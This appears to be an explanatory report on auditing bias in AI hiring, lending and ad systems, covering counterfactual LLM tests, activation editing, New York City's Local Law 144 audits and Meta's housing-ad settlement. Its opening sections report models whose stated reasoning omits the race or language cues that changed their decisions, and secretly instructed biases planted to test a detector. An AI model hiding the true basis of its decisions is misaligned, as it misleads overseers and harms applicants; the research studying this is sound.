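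One pair of loan applications shows how the reasoning can hide such a shift. In both, a janitor who reported an income of $156,564 wanted a loan for a motorcycle. When the applicant was described as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the loan, and in its reasoning the income was described as implausible for a janitor and possibly fraudulent. When the same applicant was described as African American, the model approved the loan, and the income was described as strong. Anyone who read only the rejection would have found its reasoning sensible. Ethnicity was cited in the reasoning for only 1.7% of the pairs in which changing it changed the decision.

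The models' reasoning did include some of the factors that influenced their decisions. In one hiring test, moving the candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, and location appeared in the reasoning for every pair of applications where the decision changed. Fluent English improved applicants' chances in loan decisions by Gemma and Gemini without appearing in the reasoning. When the researchers tested it in hiring, it produced a shift of 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time. A model's stated reasons can therefore accurately include a large influence and still omit a smaller one that matters more legally.

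The reasoning of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics unusually often. The system flagged 30 factors in the other six models but filtered out 27 of them for Grok, 10 because Grok mentioned them and 17 because the effect was not significant. For one race-related factor in university admissions, Grok's reasoning discussed race in 67.5% of ordinary applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It inferred applicants' backgrounds from their names and sometimes credited the applicants with adding diversity. In loan decisions, it mentioned demographics and called them irrelevant, which the checker could also count as citing them.

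Grok's empty cell in the table therefore doesn't mean that it treated university applicants equally. The system counts only influences that are missing from a model's stated reasons. An auditor looking for discrimination would also need to count influences that appear in those reasons.

To test the system, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 factors, they instructed the model to favor one side or the other, either secretly or openly, which made 80 cases. The system caught 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), identified the direction of each one correctly, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six secret biases because the checker misclassified the factor as cited in the reasoning.

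This was easier than finding a natural bias, because the secret instructions told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, whereas the natural shifts were at most 6 points. The researchers also chose the 20 factors from those the system had already proposed, so the check didn't test whether the system could come up with the right factors. With the usual number of applications, the system has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4 to 5 points and will often miss smaller ones. When the researchers repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B five times, they found a gender bias every time but a bias toward ethnic minorities only twice, so a test that finds no bias is weak evidence that a model is fair.

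### Finding the fault and fixing it

A test can also find little bias because its prompts give few details about the job. Earlier researchers had found that instructing a model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with short prompts, then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Every prompt still contained one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which warned of legal consequences for favoring any group.

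With the added details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason briefly before deciding, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference.

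The models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because the models also favored anonymous applicants in alumni groups at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those in groups at Georgetown or Emory.

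What did work was editing the models from the inside. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks recorded the average activations for texts about people of one race, did the same for the other, and used the difference between the averages to find the direction along which the model represents race. Then, while the model read an application, they moved its activations to a neutral point along that direction. If *v* is an activation, *u* the direction (with length 1) and *m* the midpoint between the two groups, the edited activation is:

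*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) *u*

After the edit, the activation's position along *u* is always *m*, whatever the applicant's race, and everything at right angles to *u* stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender in every layer of four open-weight models. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also reduced the bias toward graduates of historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using texts that contained no résumés.

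The repair also lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that cannot explain the whole increase here, because closing a 12-point gap entirely by raising the less favored group would have raised the average by only 6 points.

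These results give some support to Buijsman's view that lasting repairs depend on knowing the cause of an error. Black-box testing found the fault, but neither instructing the model nor anonymizing résumés fixed it. The successful repair required access to the model's internals, and the researchers had to know which factor was influencing its decisions and how the model represented that factor. They did not need the model's own account of its decisions or an explanation of why it had come to favor some applicants, which nobody has established.

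Supporters of the outcome argument could reply that an employer should test several models and use the one with the smallest gap, which Karvonen and Marks never tried. GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that such a model may exist. But Gao and colleagues gave the models only basic facts about each job, and Karvonen and Marks found little bias with sparse prompts. An employer would have to repeat the comparison with its own prompts, and again whenever it changed them.

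An employer that pays to use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot edit its activations. It could instead submit every application under two different names and have a person decide whenever the model's answers differed. The employer would not need to know the cause of the bias, but this would double the number of queries and miss bias triggered by other clues, such as the applicant's college. Responsibility is hard to assign to one company because the developer controls the model's internals but the employer writes the prompt. The same model can look fair in the developer's tests and biased when the employer uses it.

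### What altered applications can miss

Testers find only the factors they think to test. Arcuschin and colleagues' system bases its guesses on 30 applications per task, so it will miss any factor that appears in none of them or that the proposing model overlooks. People can add their own factors to the list, which helps if they know the field. A model that recognizes an application as a test may also treat it differently from a real one.

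It is hard to change only one thing in an application. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 235 of their 556 candidate factors (42%), including 65% of those for hiring, because the paired applications differed in other important ways. For example, the system tried to make applicants look older by adding jobs from twenty years earlier and younger by squeezing their careers into three years. This also changed how much experience they had, and none of the sampled pairs passed the check for such differences. Employment law protects age, so the discarded tests included some that a regulator would most want.

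A tester can avoid some of these problems by writing the résumés from scratch. The system in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) generates résumés with no sign of the applicant's identity, then adds one protected trait at a time. This gives the tester more control over how the résumés in a pair differ, but the invented résumés may not resemble the ones an employer receives.

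Even a clean test may not show why a model favors some applicants. QwQ-32B favored applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it. It could have been favoring people who know languages or people who seem Hispanic. Arcuschin and colleagues tried French, German and Mandarin on four other models. In a first round of 200 pairs each, Spanish raised acceptance rates by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while French and German had little effect and the results for Mandarin were mixed. This suggests that the preference was about ethnicity, but none of these effects held up under the full procedure.

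Not every shift is wrong, either. A lender wants its model to respond to an applicant's debts, and a bank might defend a preference for clearly written applications, even though it would disadvantage many immigrants. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias" and let others judge which ones are unacceptable. The standard for that judgment has to come from outside the test, as Lechterman would expect.

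For protected traits, the law seems to supply both the standard and the test. In a 2020 decision on sex discrimination at work, the US Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*).

### Whether anyone can change race alone

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this picture of discrimination is mistaken. Kohler-Hausmann starts from the widely held view that race is a product of history and social practice. If so, a tester can't change a person's race while keeping everything else the same, because race affects what everything else means. For example, if a Black and a White applicant have the same high school diploma, an employer who knows about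 segregated and underfunded schools may read the two diplomas differently, so the applicants differ in more than race even though their credentials match on paper.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that a change in outcome is not what makes an action discriminatory. If a shopkeeper overcharged people because they had freckles, we would think this odd or mean, but not the kind of discrimination that justifies constitutional amendments. Race is different because of the social hierarchy behind it. In another example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with the same résumé, wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. Whether that is sex discrimination depends on what we think employers may fairly expect people to wear, which the experiment cannot determine.

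She calls paired tests important and valuable, and doesn't want researchers to give them up. She thinks they are persuasive because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. The tests provide evidence that someone violated that standard, but they do not isolate the effect of race.

Many researchers avoid the problem by measuring the effect of *perceived* race. A tester can change the name on a résumé, which changes what the reader believes about the applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. They note that its supporters commonly equate the effect with disparate treatment, the legal claim that someone treated a person worse because of a protected trait. If the two are equivalent, a paired test could establish or discredit such a claim in court, so it matters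 what the test measures.

Mossé and colleagues argue that race can be a cause even though it is socially constructed. They compare race to color. If a bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Red is a more abstract description of the same color. Similarly, they treat race as an abstract description of many specific attributes and social relations. On their account, race causes an outcome if changing race by changing some of those attributes or relations would change the outcome.

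On this account, testers cannot alter race while leaving all its components unchanged, but they don't need to. They must instead say which attributes they count as part of race, and others can challenge the list. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that drawing up the list still requires moral judgment. Their reply preserves the idea that race can be a cause, but it does not refute much of what Kohler-Hausmann says about the judgments built into a test.

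Anyone who tests a hiring model has to decide which details of an application to vary as signs of race and which to hold fixed as credentials. Karvonen and Marks varied membership in a Morehouse alumni group as a sign of race, though they concede that a college can also signal prestige or region. Another tester might treat the membership as a credential and hold it fixed. The study's best evidence that race was involved came from editing the direction that represented race inside the models, which reduced their preference for graduates of historically Black colleges. This tested the role of race more directly than submitting more résumés could have.

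The choice of what to hold fixed also determines which harms a test can reveal. A test that swaps only names keeps schools, addresses and work histories the same, but these often differ between real applicants of different races. A model that marks down schools attended mostly by Black students could treat every pair of names equally and still reject Black applicants at a much higher rate. To detect that, an auditor would have to compare selection rates among actual applicants, for instance by calculating impact ratios.

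## New York City's hiring law: mandatory outcome audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that rely on automated hiring tools have had to publish audits showing how applicants of different races and sexes fare. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The audits cover only outcomes. An employer must report what share of each group advanced, but neither the employer nor the auditor has to find out why the shares differ.

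### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to screen candidates for a job or promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit results on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice and tell them which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

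The law doesn't require a tool to pass the audit, so an employer whose results show a large gap between groups can publish them and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The notice is the closest thing to a stated reason, but an employer can post it before anyone applies, and it doesn't include the reasons a particular candidate was rejected. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, requires it.

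The city's rules limit the audit requirement to employers that rely on a tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one would need an audit. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

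### Calculating the impact ratio

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who move forward. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the rates are 50% and 40%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For the women it is:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

The men have a ratio of 1 because they were selected at the highest rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combined groups such as Black women.

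People often judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws. Under the rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women in this example are exactly at that threshold. Because the rule is only a rule of thumb, a lower ratio can prompt an investigation or a disparate impact lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome, and a higher ratio doesn't rule out liability. Local Law 144 does not adopt the rule. In one worked example in the city's regulations, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the regulations attach no consequence to that figure.

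One person's result can change a small group's ratio a lot. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must publish the group's size and selection rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this excludes some of the people the law is supposed to protect, because Native Americans and Pacific Islanders each make up less than 2% of the city's population. Both work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells audit software.

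Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the interview rates are 6% for women and 14% for men, a ratio of 0.43.

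### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers began saving copies.

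The final sample had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and job position. The reports came from 31 organizations, including some vendors, and covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software would fall under the law.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The researchers also counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both together separately, and 23% of these breakdowns contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a comparison of men and women alone. In 41% of the low results, a non-White group advanced at less than four-fifths the rate of White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

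This doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. An audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, some based on very few people, so one can easily be low by chance. The audits are also weak evidence that the other half don't discriminate, partly because of the data behind them.

The city allows an auditor to use *test data*, which does not come from real use of the tool, if there are too few real records. About 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in another 9%. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores favor one group over another only by chance, so the results could not show how the tool treats real people. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

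Auditors may also pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. For example, one employer might advance 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. If the other employers in the pool advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the combined ratio is 0.96, and the first employer can publish that figure.

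Gerchick and colleagues could rarely tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. They found identical results in reports from different companies, and thought JetBlue, Pfizer and two others had probably published parts of the same analysis of tools from HireVue, a hiring software vendor. Pooling data across employers may explain the identical results, but the reports did not make this clear.

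Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

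### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those who don't out of the ratios. This happened in 83% of the audits, and in several of them, far more applicants were missing this information than provided it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Among applicants whose sex is known, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a comfortable ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and 10 of them advance. The table shows what the ratio would be if the employer knew their sex.

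| Who the 50 unknown applicants are | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | Women 0.90 |
| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 55 of 150 (37%) | Women 0.73 |
| 10 successful men, 40 rejected women | 60 of 110 (55%) | 45 of 140 (32%) | Women 0.59 |
| 10 successful women, 40 rejected men | 50 of 140 (36%) | 55 of 110 (50%) | Men 0.71 |

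The same incomplete records are therefore consistent with a serious disadvantage for either women or men. These are extreme cases, and an even mix of men and women would change the ratio much less.

Someone reading a published audit knows less than this, because the employer has to state how many applicants are of unknown race or sex but not how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and there are *x* unknown applicants, then:

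*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the example, the women's rate could be from 45/150 (30%) to 95/150 (63%). Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.6 and 1.27 for the women.

When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who don't. Neither figure shows that employers broke the four-fifths rule, but many published ratios of 0.8 or higher don't rule out a violation. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of applicants who didn't disclose their race or sex, which would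 narrow the range of possible ratios.

### Employers that published nothing

Wright and colleagues studied the law from an applicant's point of view in its first months. In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job ads of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They may have missed some notices, because employers can send them by email and the students did not apply for jobs.

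The researchers could not call the other employers noncompliant. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law without knowing whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

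Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues' higher figure of 53% counts audits with at least one low ratio and comes from a larger, later collection. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withhold bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

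Employers have a financial motive not to publish audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine rather than publish evidence that the EEOC or a rejected applicant could use against the client.

Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier reports, and without version numbers it was hard to know whether a tool had changed.

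### Complaints and enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the mayoral administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources for enforcement.

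In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department.

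Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and produced the identical HireVue results that Gerchick and colleagues noticed. They also report that the department chose the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. The review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not uncover any that had published nothing.

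Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. But most of the test complaints never reached the department, and without a notice, few applicants would know that a tool had screened them. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers obey the law.

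Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to look for violations on its own. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The department accepted 10 of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and to get technical help reviewing audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to study why so few people complained.

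In September 2026, under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In October it joined two other city agencies in a policy statement that relying on an algorithm does not excuse a company for breaking the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). These changes could make Local Law 144 easier to enforce.

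Employers' duties under the law have not changed, however. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no planned rules on hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires only a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. A council bill from May would create an office to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

### What a better law could fix

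Lawmakers could fix many of these faults without requiring anyone to explain a tool's decisions. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the score. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and auditors to measure disparities at the cutoffs employers actually use. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want regulators to test a small sample of audited systems themselves, because auditors depend on data their clients supply. Some demographic data would still be missing because applicants can decline to give it, but auditors could report the uncertainty more openly.

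Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. At present, employers have to publish their impact ratios but don't have to improve them. The law has therefore barely tested the claim that organizations will reduce unfair outcomes when they face penalties for them. The court-supervised target for Meta's housing ads was a stronger test of that claim.

Even a well-designed outcome audit would not reveal the cause of a gap. Suppose a résumé screener has an impact ratio of 0.7 for women. The software might mark down career breaks, or the employer's advertising might have attracted women with less relevant experience than the men. Either could produce this ratio. The employer could switch to a tool with a smaller gap without finding the cause, but switching might not help much if the advertising caused the gap.

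A tool with a ratio of 1 can still treat individuals unfairly. If it wrongly rejects ten women because of career breaks and wrongly advances ten other women, its selection rate for women stays the same. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino warn that equal selection rates don't show that a tool judges individuals fairly, and they recommend counterfactual analysis as well. Testing a tool with altered applications can reveal decisions that flip in both directions, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B.

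An impact ratio also doesn't show a rejected applicant which entry in her file to dispute. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to disclose what kinds of personal data a tool analyzes and where the data came from, but won't require them to commission bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). An earlier version of the bill would also have required employers to state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that requirement.

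## Meta's housing ads: a court-supervised outcome target

New York City lets an employer publish a poor impact ratio and change nothing. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to meet a stricter requirement. From January 2023, an agreement that a federal court could enforce required it to keep the audiences for most of its housing ads close to a demographic benchmark. Meta did not have to explain why its software had skewed those audiences.

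### How delivery skews an audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, such as adults who live near an apartment building, in a step called targeting. The budget rarely covers everyone eligible, so Meta's software decides which of them see the ad, a step called delivery. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues investigated in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) whether delivery could favor some groups even when the advertiser had not.

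The researchers ran pairs of ads with the same targeting, so that the advertiser's choices could not explain a difference in who saw them. Meta tells advertisers the sex, age and location of an ad's viewers but not their race. Researchers can infer race by uploading lists of people from public voter records, with only Black voters from some areas and only White voters from others. A viewer's location then indicates the viewer's race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe this technique and use it again in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

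Ali and colleagues found that ads reached a skewed audience even when the targeting was very inclusive. An ad's content affected who saw it because Meta's software predicts which users will find an ad relevant. The budget also had an effect, since advertisers compete for users and some users cost more to reach. An advertiser who wanted everyone to hear about an apartment could therefore reach mainly one group without knowing it. Working from outside, the researchers identified some of the factors behind the skew, but not how the software made its predictions.

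The government's case began before the study. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about Facebook's housing ads in August 2018 and issued a formal charge in March 2019. But Imana and colleagues credit academic research, along with journalism and civil rights audits, with showing that Meta needed to change its delivery software.

### A result instead of an explanation

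In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the suit alleged disparate treatment, claiming that Meta had designed algorithms that relied on protected traits such as race and sex. It also alleged disparate impact, meaning that the algorithms affected protected groups differently, whatever Meta intended.

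No court ruled on either claim. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act and a trivial sum for a company of its size. The threat of a trial probably mattered more than the penalty. If the two sides failed to agree on numerical targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would lapse and the department could resume its lawsuit.

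Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. The agreement required an explanation only if Meta missed a target. Meta would then have to report the likely cause and what it was doing about it. After two misses in a row, the department could begin a process that might end in court.

An earlier settlement, reached in 2019 with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, focused on the system's inputs. Meta agreed to remove targeting options that described protected groups. It also modified a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. According to Imana and colleagues, a later audit still found demographic bias in the modified tool. The 2022 settlement ended the tool's use for housing ads, and Cormican (2022), in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing,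 employment, credit advertisers*, announced that Meta would also retire it for employment and credit ads.

### Measuring the gap

The settlement counts *impressions*, the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. The eligible audience is the set of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all ad impressions this audience received over those 30 days, so people who use Facebook heavily count for more than people who rarely log in. The group's *delivery ratio* is its share of one particular ad's impressions.

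*Variance*, which here does not have its usual statistical meaning, is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each misplaced impression twice, as a surplus for one group and a shortfall for another.

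Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates their race from their surnames and zip codes, and compares four categories: Black, Hispanic, White and everyone else.

*Coverage* is the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a given limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out coverage targets that rose in three stages. By the end of 2023, 91.7% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance by sex of at most 10%, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit for estimated race. The targets were lower for a stricter limit of 5%, and a separate set of targets covered all ads with at least 300 impressions.

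A variance of 10% is a fairly loose limit. In the example above, men see the ad at two-thirds the rate of women, which would fail the four-fifths rule if seeing an ad counted as being selected. A 45/55 split, with a variance of 5%, would just satisfy the rule.

The limit protects small groups even less. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and receive 1% of an ad's impressions, the variance can be as low as 9%. Meta could count that ad as a success at the 10% limit even though it hardly reached Black users. The ad would fail the 5% limit, but for race, Meta had to meet that limit on only 61.0% of the larger ads.

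### Adjusting the bids

Whenever a user opens Facebook, the ads that target that user compete in an automated auction. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

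While a housing ad runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and adjusts the bids. As a made-up example, suppose the software estimates that a woman has a 4% chance of clicking on an apartment ad and a man has a 2% chance. With a bid of $1 and a quality score of 0.01, the ad scores 0.05 in the auction for the woman and 0.03 in the auction for the man. If the best competing ad scores 0.04 in both auctions, only the woman sees the apartment ad. If the VRS multiplies the bid for the man by 1.75, the ad's score rises to 0.045 and he sees it too.

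The software still predicts that the man is less likely to click, but the higher bid offsets that prediction. Nobody needs to know whether the prediction is accurate or what it is based on.

Meta used machine learning to build the part of the VRS that decides whether to raise or lower a bid. This part receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used those traits directly. Advertisers cannot see the adjustments or what they cost, so the VRS is in effect a second opaque system, added to correct the first.

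### What the reviewer could check

The settlement required an independent reviewer to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm's fees. For each ad, Meta sent Guidehouse the number of impressions each group had received, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024) covers January to April of that year, and the October report of the same title covers May to August. Meta met every target in both periods.

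| Limit on variance | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ads with at least 300 impressions** | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| **Ads with more than 1,000 impressions** | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
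| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but both sets came from the same data. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no independent access to Meta's records, so it could do little to verify the impression counts. It was also not told what the ads cost.

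Guidehouse tested Meta's calculation method on artificial data. While following up on those tests, Meta discovered that a software fault was making its samples of the eligible audience too small, and it replaced the software in January 2024. According to the June report, Meta's calculations had also left out some housing ads that advertisers had labeled as credit or employment ads as well. Guidehouse redid the figures with these ads included, and Meta still met the targets.

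The race figures are less certain than they appear in the table. Meta assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability that the user belongs to it is at least 50%, and it adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. Guidehouse found that coverage on the artificial data changed with the probability cutoff, but it accepted 50% as standard practice. Meta met one race target by only 1.3 percentage points in early 2024, so a different cutoff might have changed that result.

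### An outside test

Imana and colleagues bought their own ads to find out what the VRS did. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta may reject real housing ads that lack the label, so the researchers used six other ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They expected Meta to deliver some of these unevenly.

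Each version had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, White men, Black women and White women. The two versions went to different lists so that they wouldn't bid against each other. The researchers repeated the experiment on three sets of lists, once to measure race and once to measure sex, which made 36 pairs.

The variance by race was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the VRS, it was below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex had less room to improve because it was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs.

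These results depend on an estimate because outsiders can't see the eligible ratios Meta uses. Imana and colleagues substituted the average delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS. This favors the VRS, since those ads are likely to be close to their own average. However, the researchers checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. About 43% of the matched people were Black and 45% were men, almost the same as the delivery averages of 42% and 45%. The reduction in racial skew therefore seems to be real.

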